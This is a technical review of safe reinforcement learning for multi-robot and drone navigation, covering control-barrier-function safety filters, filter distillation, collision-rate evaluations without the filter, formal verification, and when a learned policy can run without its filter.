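Gadipudi and colleagues designed a method that covers the missing states without executing unsafe actions. In their task, disc-shaped robots with a radius of 15 centimetres cross a 10-metre-square arena, each to its own goal. The arena has two or four round obstacles, which are resampled for every episode. Some robots set their velocity (single-integrator dynamics), while others set their acceleration and so have momentum (double-integrator dynamics). A central CBF filter corrects all their actions during training, and afterwards each robot runs the policy alone. In the local-sensing version, each robot observes only the walls and whatever lies within 2.5 or 3 metres.

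One part of the training uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from executed actions and so avoids the problems of action aliasing. Besides the critic q, a second network estimates V, the value of a fairly good action in the current situation. The difference A = q − V measures how much better the executed action was than that. The policy learns to copy the executed actions, weighted in proportion to exp(3A), so an action with A = 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with A = 0. Actions that the filter corrected get up to six times more weight.

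The other part, off-support safety-filter distillation, trains the policy in states that the filtered robots rarely or never reach. For each update, the software assembles 256 states:

- 40% are artificial states with robots within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or each other, and heading towards it.
- 30% come directly from the training data.
- 30% are states from the training data with random changes to the robots' positions and, if they have momentum, their velocities.

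In each state, a simple controller proposes an action that moves towards the goal and around obstacles, the filter corrects it, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected action. This adds no risk of collision because no robot moves. Unlike DAgger, the method relies on the designer to guess which states the unfiltered policy might reach.

None of the training runs had a collision. But when Gadipudi and colleagues tested some of the policies without the filter every 10,000 steps, the early versions collided in almost every episode. The collision rate fell below 20% within 50,000 to 80,000 steps and ended near 5%.

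### Which part of the training matters

The ablation used robots with momentum and local sensing. Each variant trained with three robots and four obstacles, then also ran with sixteen robots and two obstacles without retraining. Each entry gives the percentage of episodes with a collision, then the percentage of robots that reached their goals, both measured with the filter off. The figures come from three training seeds with 100 episodes each.

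| Training | 3 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 98.3 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.7 |
| IQL alone | 8.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.9 |
| Distillation alone | 0.0 / 93.2 | 2.0 / 92.6 |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0 / 95.4 | 13.0 / 99.6 |
| IQL and distillation (full method) | 0.0 / 93.4 | 7.0 / 99.6 |

Learning from executed actions removed most of the collisions in the training scenes but none in the crowded ones. Distillation had a larger effect, and with it even SAC had no collisions in the training scenes.

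The evidence that IQL is safer than SAC when both use distillation is a drop from 13% to 7% with sixteen robots, and it is weak because there were only three seeds. Distillation alone was even safer, but fewer robots reached their goals. Training with distillation alone gives the policy no reward signal, so the policy can only imitate the simple controller and the filter.

The training scenes were also a poor guide to choosing the distillation weight. When Gadipudi and colleagues cut the weight from 50 to 10, the policies still had no collisions in the three-robot training scenes, and the share of robots that reached their goals rose from 93.4% to 97.9%. An engineer tuning the method on those scenes would therefore choose the lower weight. But with sixteen robots, that weight raised the collision rate from 7% to 36%, whereas a weight of 100 lowered it to 1.3%.

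### Other sensors, larger teams and real drones

The 1,800 collision-free episodes described earlier all came from the full method with local sensing, in its training scenes. When each robot instead observed the whole scene, with three robots and four obstacles, robots hit obstacles in 7.3% of episodes if they set their own velocity and 8.3% if they had momentum. There were no other collisions. This policy cut inside the safety margin where two obstacles left a narrow gap. The local-sensing policy waited, and 4 to 6% fewer of its robots reached their goals.

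Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two versions also use different networks. The full-observation network receives the scene as one list of positions and sizes. The local-sensing network processes each nearby object separately and receives the filter's h for it. With an unlimited sensing range, the local-sensing network also had no collisions in the setting with three robots and four obstacles. The network and its inputs therefore probably matter more than the range.

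The second network accepts any number of objects, so a policy trained with three robots can run on a larger team. In scenes with two obstacles, teams of up to eight robots had no collisions. When robots started and finished at random places, the collision rate stayed below 1% for teams of up to sixteen and reached 3.3% at twenty. When they started on a circle and all had to cross its centre, collisions appeared with more than twelve robots. A test with more robots should therefore vary the layout as well as the number.

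The multi-robot version of CBF-RL did far worse than the one-robot version. With one robot, it collided in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots that had momentum and four obstacles, it collided in 44% of episodes with local sensing and 67% with full observation, and only about 12% of robots reached their goals. This is weak evidence against the original method, because Yang and colleagues used PPO, while Gadipudi and colleagues re-implemented the method on multi-robot SAC. Gadipudi and colleagues compared three penalty weights with one seed each, and the largest did best, so a larger one might have done better. Even with the filter on, no more than 13% of robots reached their goals in the four-obstacle scenes, so these policies had not learned the task.

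Gadipudi and colleagues flew quadrotors 18 times without the safety filter. In 17 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. Two of those flights used five drones, although the policy had trained with three. In the remaining flight, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles and the policy steered them into each other. One failure in 18 flights is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. The drones also flew a slowed-down version of the task, and the flights did not test onboard sensing because a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions.

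### How far a policy can cross the margin

Gadipudi and colleagues also measure how badly each proposal breaks the filter's rule. For a robot that sets its own velocity v, the CBF residual is the shortfall from the condition a·v ≥ −αh:

ν = max(−αh − a·v, 0)

The residual is zero for a permitted proposal and otherwise equals the excess approach speed. For the agent 0.5 metres from the wall, with α = 1, a proposal of 0.6 metres per second has a residual of 0.1, and a proposal of 2.0 has a residual of 1.5. The "min" part of the CBF-RL penalty is the negative of this residual. A tester can compute the residual at every step of a filter-off run without running the filter.

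A small residual limits how far the robot can cross the safety margin. In a step of length Δt, the robot moves by Δt·v. Distance to a round obstacle is a convex function of position, so the true h after the step is at least as large as a straight-line estimate:

h(next) ≥ h + Δt a·v

The definition of the residual gives a·v ≥ −αh − ν, and therefore

h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − Δt ν

Suppose the robot starts with h ≥ 0, the residual never exceeds ν, and αΔt is between 0 and 1. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

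h ≥ −Δt ν [1 + (1 − αΔt) + (1 − αΔt)² + …] = −ν/α

At h = −ν/α, the filter's rule requires the robot to retreat at speed ν, so a robot whose policy falls short of that speed by at most ν will at least stop approaching.

Gadipudi and colleagues use α = 3 per second, Δt = 0.05 seconds and a margin of 7.5 centimetres for an obstacle. If a robot starts at the edge of the margin and its policy exceeds the permitted approach speed by 0.15 metres per second at every step, the first step takes it at most 0.75 centimetres into the margin and the second at most 1.39 centimetres in total. However long the run, the robot never gets more than 0.15/3 = 0.05 metres, or 5 centimetres, into the margin, so it stays at least 2.5 centimetres from the obstacle. The robot cannot collide with the obstacle if the residual stays below 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second.

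A larger error can also be harmless if it is brief. One step with a residual of 1 metre per second takes the robot at most 5 centimetres into the margin, and the robot starts to back out if its next proposals obey the rule. Two such steps in a row can take it 9.25 centimetres in, which is enough to hit the obstacle.

This bound assumes a small residual in every state the robot visits, including unfamiliar ones, so it does not contradict the imitation-learning theory, in which errors build up. Distillation is meant to make that assumption true. If the filter's corrected action obeys the rule and the policy's action differs from it by e, the residual for an obstacle or wall is at most e.

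### The coverage assumption

The distillation loss measures how well the policy imitates the filter on average over the distillation states. To turn it into a collision probability, Gadipudi and colleagues have to assume that those states cover the ones the policy visits without the filter. This means there must be a constant C such that, at any step, the probability that the unfiltered policy is in any given set of states is at most C times the probability that a state drawn for distillation is in that set. If the policy is in a narrow gap 2% of the time and only 0.1% of the distillation states lie there, C must be at least 20, and if none of them lie there, no value of C is large enough.

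For robots that set their own velocity and start in the safe set, the probability of a collision with a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

C × E[ν²] / (αρ)²

where E[ν²] is the average squared residual over the distillation states and ρ is the margin. In scenes with five robots, the local-sensing policies had a root-mean-square residual of 0.05 metres per second. With C = 1, the bound is (0.05/0.225)², or 4.9% per step. For a whole run, it has to be multiplied by the number of steps, so it passes 100% after 21 steps, about one second. Yet these policies collided in only 0.7% of episodes, each of which can last 1,000 steps. The theorem gives a reason to expect fewer collisions as the loss falls, but its bound is too loose to certify these policies.

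Gadipudi and colleagues found that a higher loss tended to go with a higher collision rate across 21 policies for robots that set their own velocity (rank correlation 0.86). However, the loss cannot be used to detect an unfamiliar scene, because it depends only on the distillation states. When the policies from the five-robot scenes ran with sixteen robots, their loss was unchanged, but the residual in the states they visited rose from 0.05 to 0.17 metres per second and the collision rate rose from 0.7% to 16.3%. Checking coverage in a new scene requires running the policy there without its filter.

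### Why momentum weakens the guarantee

A robot with momentum controls its acceleration, so the filter has to consider its approach speed as well as its distance. It uses the quantity

ψ = (rate of change of h) + α₁h

and allows ψ to fall no faster than α₂ψ per second. A robot can be outside the safety margin and still have a negative ψ because it is approaching too fast. In some of these states, no available acceleration satisfies the rule. The filter then relaxes the rule, so the corrected action that the policy learns to imitate may itself be unsafe.

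Discrete time steps add a further error to the bound on h. Gadipudi and colleagues simulated a worst case, in which a robot approaches an obstacle at an angle, and found that this error took up 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre margin. They therefore rely on measured collision rates for robots with momentum. The ablation, the tests with up to twenty robots and the drone flights all used policies for such robots, so the evidence that these policies are safe is experimental.

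### Building the test set

A filter-off test needs separate results for at least four groups of episodes, because an average over all of them can hide a failure in one.

| Group | What changes from training | Example of a failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | nothing | the policy relied on corrections |
| Near-boundary starts | initial positions and velocities | the policy cannot recover from a small error |
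| Changed dynamics | mass, friction or braking strength | the policy brakes too late |
| More robots or new layouts | number and arrangement of objects | the policy avoids one object and hits another |

Each group needs enough episodes for its own upper limit, and each should also run with the filter on.

**Near-boundary starts.** *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, a 2026 paper on training filters, notes that paths that barely avoid a violation are informative but rare under uniform sampling. A tester can instead find the lowest values of h in the filtered training data and start episodes below them. In the earlier wall example, the filtered data end 0.17 metres from the wall, so test episodes could start between 0.02 and 0.17 metres away. If the filter keeps a margin, a robot can also start at rest inside that margin, where it has not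 hit anything and can still back out. The policy's other inputs, such as the previous action, have to match the new starting state. For a policy trained by distillation, the tester needs a different method of generating states from the one used in training, or the test states will resemble the training states.

**Starts from which no policy could stay safe.** *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls a state unviable if the system cannot reliably avoid failure from it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines the largest set of safe states that some policy can keep the system in, and proves that no policy can guarantee safety for all time from a state outside that set. Finding the set exactly is usually practical only for small systems, but a simpler check can confirm that many starts are fair, meaning that some policy could stay safe from them.

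Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, start their simulated vehicles only in states from which they can still avoid a collision. Their filter judges safety by simulating what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. A braking check can reject a start from which swerving would have worked, so it helps to sort starts into three groups:

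- Braking keeps the system safe.
- Braking fails, but the filter or a search finds another safe path.
- No method finds a safe path.

The policy's violation rate should cover only the first two groups. Results for the third group should be reported separately, because failing to find a safe path does not prove that none exists.

**Changed dynamics.** *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) trains agents with gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia settings from 0.3 to 1.7, then tests them from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The test also adds obstacles, so a drop in safety could come from either change. Changing one factor at a time would separate their effects. The tester also has to repeat the braking check for each change. For example, halving the braking strength of Gadipudi and colleagues' robots doubles their stopping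 distance from 0.33 metres to 0.67, so a start 0.5 metres from an obstacle may no longer be fair.

**New layouts.** Xu and colleagues trained driving policies on a map of either a roundabout or an intersection. The best group was trained with a CBF penalty but no filter. When run without a filter, these policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on the map they were trained on and 0.59 on the other. Unfamiliar layouts can therefore cause failures even when no filter has narrowed the training data, so a comparison group trained without a filter matters here too.

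In another experiment, Xu and colleagues further trained less safe policies with a filter and an intervention penalty, on either the policies' original map or the other one. With the filter off, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. The test used the same maps as the extra training, so it does not show how these policies would drive on a third map.

Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, offer a useful model for testing on progressively harder layouts. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on five maps, then tested it on three new ones with increasingly different obstacles and narrower gaps. On the training maps, their policy succeeded in 95.1% of episodes without its filter and 99.7% with it. They report results on the new maps only with the filter on, where the policy succeeded in 98.8%, 88.6% and 61.4% of episodes. Because even the filtered system failed often on the hardest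 map, a filter-off result there would be hard to interpret without the filter-on result for comparison. Their version of CBF-RL lost only half a percentage point on the training maps when they removed its filter, but it succeeded in just 31.0% of episodes on the hardest new map with the filter on. A policy's lack of dependence on its filter in familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in others.

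**Searching for failures.** Even a large random test can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand. Random testing needed a median of about 110,000 episodes to find a fall. Using a network that predicted which starting poses were risky reduced the median to 33. The network had learned from earlier versions of the same policies, which fell more often. With a working filter, the training log contains no such failures, so to collect them the tester has to save earlier versions of the policy and run them in simulation with the filter off.

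Tests that favour hard starts overstate the violation rate in ordinary use, unless the tester weights each result by how common its start is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this weighting to estimate failure probabilities for proposed sets of safe starts. Suppose 1% of ordinary episodes start near the boundary, and a tester finds 20 violations in 500 episodes from those starts and none in 500 episodes from other starts. The pooled rate is 2%, but the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 4% = 0.04%. The overall rate could be much higher than 0.04%, because finding no violations in 500 episodes is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.6% from the other starts. Running more episodes from those other starts would reduce this uncertainty more than running more from near the boundary.

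## Deciding whether the policy can run without its filter

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) ran a navigation policy on a physical indoor robot with and without a shield. With the shield, the robot never collided in 18 episodes. The shield was active on 7.8% of steps, and even then it replaced only unsafe actions. Without the shield, the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes (5 in 18). It reached its goal in 61.1% of episodes either way. The policy needed the shield on fairly few steps, but it was not fit to run without it.

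Reports often treat these three conclusions as one. Kushwaha and Biron, for example, inferred from a low intervention rate that their policy had internalised its constraint. Each conclusion needs its own evidence:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The policy is safe with its filter | few or no violations in filter-on runs, and a check that the finished system's sensors, computer and surroundings match what the filter assumes |
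| The policy rarely needs its filter | interventions per step, and the share of filter-on episodes with at least one intervention |
| The policy is fit to run alone | filter-off violations in training scenes and from fair near-boundary starts, with an upper limit below a rate chosen in advance, and adequate task success |

If the filter-on runs have no violations, the filter-off violation rate cannot exceed the share of filter-on episodes with an intervention. This is because an episode in which the filter never intervenes runs identically without it, given the same random numbers. This upper bound can be far above the actual rate. In simulation, Corsi and colleagues' shield replaced 0.12% of one indoor policy's actions. If those replacements were scattered at random over 200-step episodes, 21% of episodes would contain at least one, yet the policy had a violation in only 1.3% of episodes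 without the shield.

### The theorem behind keeping the filter

A policy that will always run with its filter may not need to pass a filter-off test. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Donggeon David Oh and colleagues, provides the main theoretical support for this. Here, a state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there forever, with certainty, and an action is safe if it is certain to lead to another safe state. The paper's theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and never changes a safe action. It also assumes that every episode starts in a safe state, rewards are bounded, and the environment and filter stay the same over time.

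Suppose training finds a policy whose return in the filtered environment is within ε of the best possible. The theorem guarantees that, with the same filter, the policy's return is also within ε of the best that any safe policy can achieve.

The proof starts by comparing the best achievable values. Let G(s, a) be the reward for executing action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows, and let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. Then

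max over all proposals a of G(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe actions a of G(s, a)

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no others. The left side updates a state's value in the filtered environment, and the right side updates it for policies restricted to safe actions. Each update shrinks the largest error in the values to at most γ times its size, so repeated updates converge to a single set of optimal values. The optimal values are therefore the same in the filtered environment as for policies restricted to safe actions.

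The proof then treats the trained policy and the filter as one combined policy. This combined policy executes the same actions as the filtered system and earns the same return, and all its actions are safe. Its shortfall is therefore also at most ε.

Neither step requires the policy's own proposals to be safe. The SAILR guarantee does cover a policy running without its filter, but only because SAILR ends the episode with a penalty whenever the policy proposes a blocked action.

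### The right policy to deploy can fail the test

Suppose the safety rule is that the agent's speed in metres per second may not exceed its distance from the wall in metres. The agent starts 0.5 metres away, and its task is to get within 0.1 metres as quickly as possible. Policy A always proposes 2.0 metres per second, while Policy B proposes half the permitted speed.

With the filter on, A finishes in 16 steps of 0.1 seconds and B in 32, and neither breaks the rule. With the filter off, A breaks the rule immediately and hits the wall during the third step, while B remains safe. If the filter will stay on, A is the better policy to deploy, even though it fails the filter-off test in every episode.

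A policy that always proposed exactly the permitted speed would be as fast as A and safe without the filter. The combined policy in the proof is of this kind, so in principle a policy can be safe without a filter and lose no return. But training on the task reward alone does not favor this policy over A, and a network may not be able to reproduce the filter's calculations from its own observations.

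### Training with a filter that stays on

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on the Circle and Goal tasks in Safety Gymnasium, with five seeds per method. Training with the stricter of their two filters, which can switch to a learned fallback policy, produced no violations. On Goal, the filtered policies earned about as much reward as SAC policies trained without a filter, and on Circle they earned clearly more.

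These results fit the theorem, but learned filters only approximate a perfect one. The violation counts also exclude violations during the filter's training. Its fallback policy took 2 million steps to train, while the task policies were compared at 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. No run removed the filter after training the task policy.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to a neural-network filter, but note that the theorem's guarantee does not extend to their learned filter. On a version of the Circle task, policies trained through the filter earned an average return of 19.2 with no violations. Policies trained without the filter earned 9.0 and were safe in 98.4% of episodes. In simulation, their method also kept a walking humanoid clear of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 runs. A policy with no filter was safe in 80.4% of runs, and their method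 earned 97% of that policy's return.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, a four-legged robot trained with a filter kept the filter on while playing against a person. It reached the target line in 7 of 10 attacks and held the person off in 7 of 10 defences. It had at least one violation in 2 of the attacks and 1 of the defences. Training with a filter had produced a capable robot, but the filter didn't prevent every violation, so a policy's safety has to be measured even when its filter stays on.

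### What a filter costs to run

The filter's computing time is its easiest drawback to measure. Gadipudi and colleagues report that with 20 robots, the joint filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step and each robot's policy takes 0.6. With three robots, the joint filter takes only 0.3 milliseconds, less than the policy, so saving computing time is a reason to remove the filter mainly in large teams.

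Faster filters further weaken the case for removing the filter. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible states into regions, each with its own formula for the corrected action, so the filter needs no numerical optimisation. Zhang and colleagues' filter needs one pass through a network, which was 18 times faster than searching 1,025 sampled actions.

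The need to gather every robot's state and proposed action in one place is a better reason to remove the filter than computing time is, because a faster calculation would still need that information. Some filters avoid the central calculation by splitting the constraints among the robots, but each robot still has to run its share.

Noisy sensing is harder to judge as a reason to remove the filter. Yang and colleagues argue that poor state estimates make filters unsuitable for humanoids, but a policy without a filter depends on the same sensors. Designers can account for noise by training the policy with it or by giving the filter a wider safety margin. Zhang and colleagues ran their filter on a physical humanoid, using laser scans taken ten times a second, but did not measure the effects of noise or delay.

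A filter can also interfere with the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter stopped a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), Chen, Mestres and colleagues warn that filters can make a system circle endlessly or stop in the wrong place. For example, if a robot's goal lies directly behind a round obstacle, the filter may cancel the robot's approach without adding sideways motion, so the robot gets stuck.

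Corsi and colleagues found that a shield can make a policy reach its goal less often even when it corrects few actions. One simulated policy, built on a model that takes in images and language, reached its goal in 80.1% of episodes alone and 68.2% with the shield, which replaced only 1.13% of its actions. That policy had been trained without the shield. Chen and colleagues reduce such problems by tuning the controller and filter together, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training through the filter also helps.

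### When the filter fails or its model is wrong

A filter is most valuable where the acceptable violation rate is very low. Showing by testing alone that a policy commits violations in fewer than one in 100,000 episodes takes about 300,000 episodes without a violation, and the tests must be repeated if the policy is retrained. A valid filter protects any policy, even an untested one, as long as the filter's assumptions hold.

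Those assumptions can fail. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address the case where the exact model is unknown. They estimate a range for each transition probability from samples and build a shield for the worst case within those ranges. They prove that the shield allows every policy that is safe in that worst case and no others. Because the ranges are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

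The filter's software can crash, and a better model does not help when it does. This is a strong reason to want a policy that is safe on its own, even when the filter will stay on. Suppose the filter is unavailable in 1% of episodes. A policy that collides in 98% of episodes without the filter would then collide in about 1% of episodes overall, while one that collides in 1% without it would collide in 0.01%.

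The calculation assumes that the filter's failures are unrelated to the policy's. If both rely on a sensor that misses an obstacle, they fail together. A policy trained by distillation or with a CBF-RL penalty can also learn the filter's mistakes. If the filter overestimates how well a robot can brake, the policy may learn to brake too late.

Where a reliable filter can run, it is usually safer to keep it. Among policies that perform equally well with the filter, the safer choice is usually the one that performs best without it. A large team of robots without central communication may be unable to run such a filter. The multi-robot results show that a policy can do well in that setting without a joint filter, but the engineer then needs evidence for the third conclusion.

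### Formal verification as an alternative

Formal verification tries to prove that a network never gives an unsafe output for any input in a stated range. For a policy f, a range of inputs X and a set of unsafe actions Y, the verifier looks for an x in X with f(x) in Y. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini call this step-wise verification in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). It needs no model of the environment, but in the worst case its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

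Corsi and colleagues keep the calculation manageable by splitting the policy into two networks. A large network processes images and instructions and outputs a short list of bounded numbers. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, takes that list along with distance or position readings and chooses the action. The researchers verify only the small network, for every list the large one could output. The table gives their simulation results.

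| Task | Inputs certified safe | Episodes with a violation, no shield | Actions replaced, with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

A policy with a larger certified share is not necessarily safer. Of the two indoor policies, the one with the larger certified share had twice as many violations. The share gives equal weight to equal volumes of the input range, but a policy may spend much of its time in the small part that the verifier could not certify. The verifier certified 77.1% of inputs for the physical robot's policy, which still collided in 5 of 18 episodes without the shield.

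The certificate also allows for error. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. To bound the rate of violations in certified regions, Corsi and colleagues multiply this 0.5% by the certified share and by the highest concentration of the policy's inputs in any part of the input range. For the custom indoor model, a concentration of 200 times the average would give a bound of 0.005 × 0.789 × 200, or 79%, which guarantees very little.

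A step-wise proof also depends on the designer choosing the right rule. Suppose a verifier proves that a robot always brakes when an obstacle is within 0.2 metres. Gadipudi and colleagues' robots need 0.33 metres to stop from full speed, so a robot could follow the rule at every step and still crash. Multi-step verification would expose this problem because it checks whether any path from the starting states can reach a collision. But it needs a model of the environment, and Marzari and colleagues explain that its approximations become more conservative as the number of steps grows.

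Filter-off counts and verification are therefore best used together. Verification covers inputs that no test episode sampled, while filter-off runs include the vehicle's motion and, on hardware, its real sensors. A tester can start extra filter-off episodes in the uncertified regions. An engineer who keeps the shield can switch it off in the certified regions, as Corsi and colleagues do, and this may save computing time.

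### What a pass shows about learning

Yang and colleagues write that their policy internalises safety, and their evidence is its behaviour without a filter. Several different kinds of policy could behave that way:

- **The reward taught the policy.** Oh and colleagues' plain SAC agents, for example, became safer during training with no filter involved.
- **The policy is cautious about everything.** In *Turning Safety into Competence*, a robot trained with a standard constrained method had no violations in ten defences against a person, but it never stopped the person from scoring. When robots trained by the same method attacked, they had a violation in all ten trials.
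- **The scenes are easy.** On the Goal task, the shortest route often misses every pillar.

A comparison group trained without the filter can show whether the reward alone was enough to teach safe behaviour. The tester can detect general caution by changing how tight the constraint is. Suppose one policy always approaches the wall at 0.1 metres per second, and another slows down as the gap shrinks. Starting 0.5 metres away, both obey the speed limit throughout a one-second episode. Starting 0.05 metres away, where the limit is 0.05 metres per second, the first policy breaks the limit immediately and hits the wall after half a second.

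If a policy's proposals follow the constraint as it changes, one can reasonably say that the policy has learned the constraint over that range. A claim about how the network represents the constraint needs evidence from inside the network, such as Zabounidis and colleagues' comparison of internal features. An engineer deciding whether to remove a filter usually needs only the behavioural claim.

### Three sample results

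A warehouse robot completes 97% of its tasks and has no violations in 3,000 episodes with its safety filter on. The filter changes 12% of its actions. With the filter off, the robot has a violation in 180 of 300 episodes, so the policy should not run without it. The strongest safety claim these results support is that the policy is safe with its filter on in the tested scenes, with a violation rate below about 0.1%. It is unknown whether training with the filter caused the failures, because there was no comparison group.

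A drone flies 1,000 episodes with its filter on and none with it off. It commits no violations, and the filter intervenes in 40 episodes. The other 960 would have been identical without the filter, so the policy rarely needs it in these scenes, and the filter-off violation rate there is at most about 5%, with 95% confidence. The test doesn't show how the drone would cope with new layouts or starts nearer the boundary.

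A team trains ten policies for a delivery robot, each with a different seed. With the filter off, each policy completes 300 episodes in the training scenes without a violation. From fair starts near the boundary, the ten policies have 2 violations in 3,000 episodes, which gives an upper limit of about 0.2% on their average violation rate. Task success is the same with and without the filter. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty have a violation in 40% of episodes, while those trained with only the penalty do as well as those trained with the filter.

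If the team decided in advance to accept a 1% violation rate in the training scenes and an average of 0.3% from near-boundary starts, it can conclude that these ten policies are fit to run without the filter in the tested conditions. It cannot attribute this result to the filter, because the penalty alone worked equally well. A newly trained policy would need its own test, because ten passes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% across training runs.
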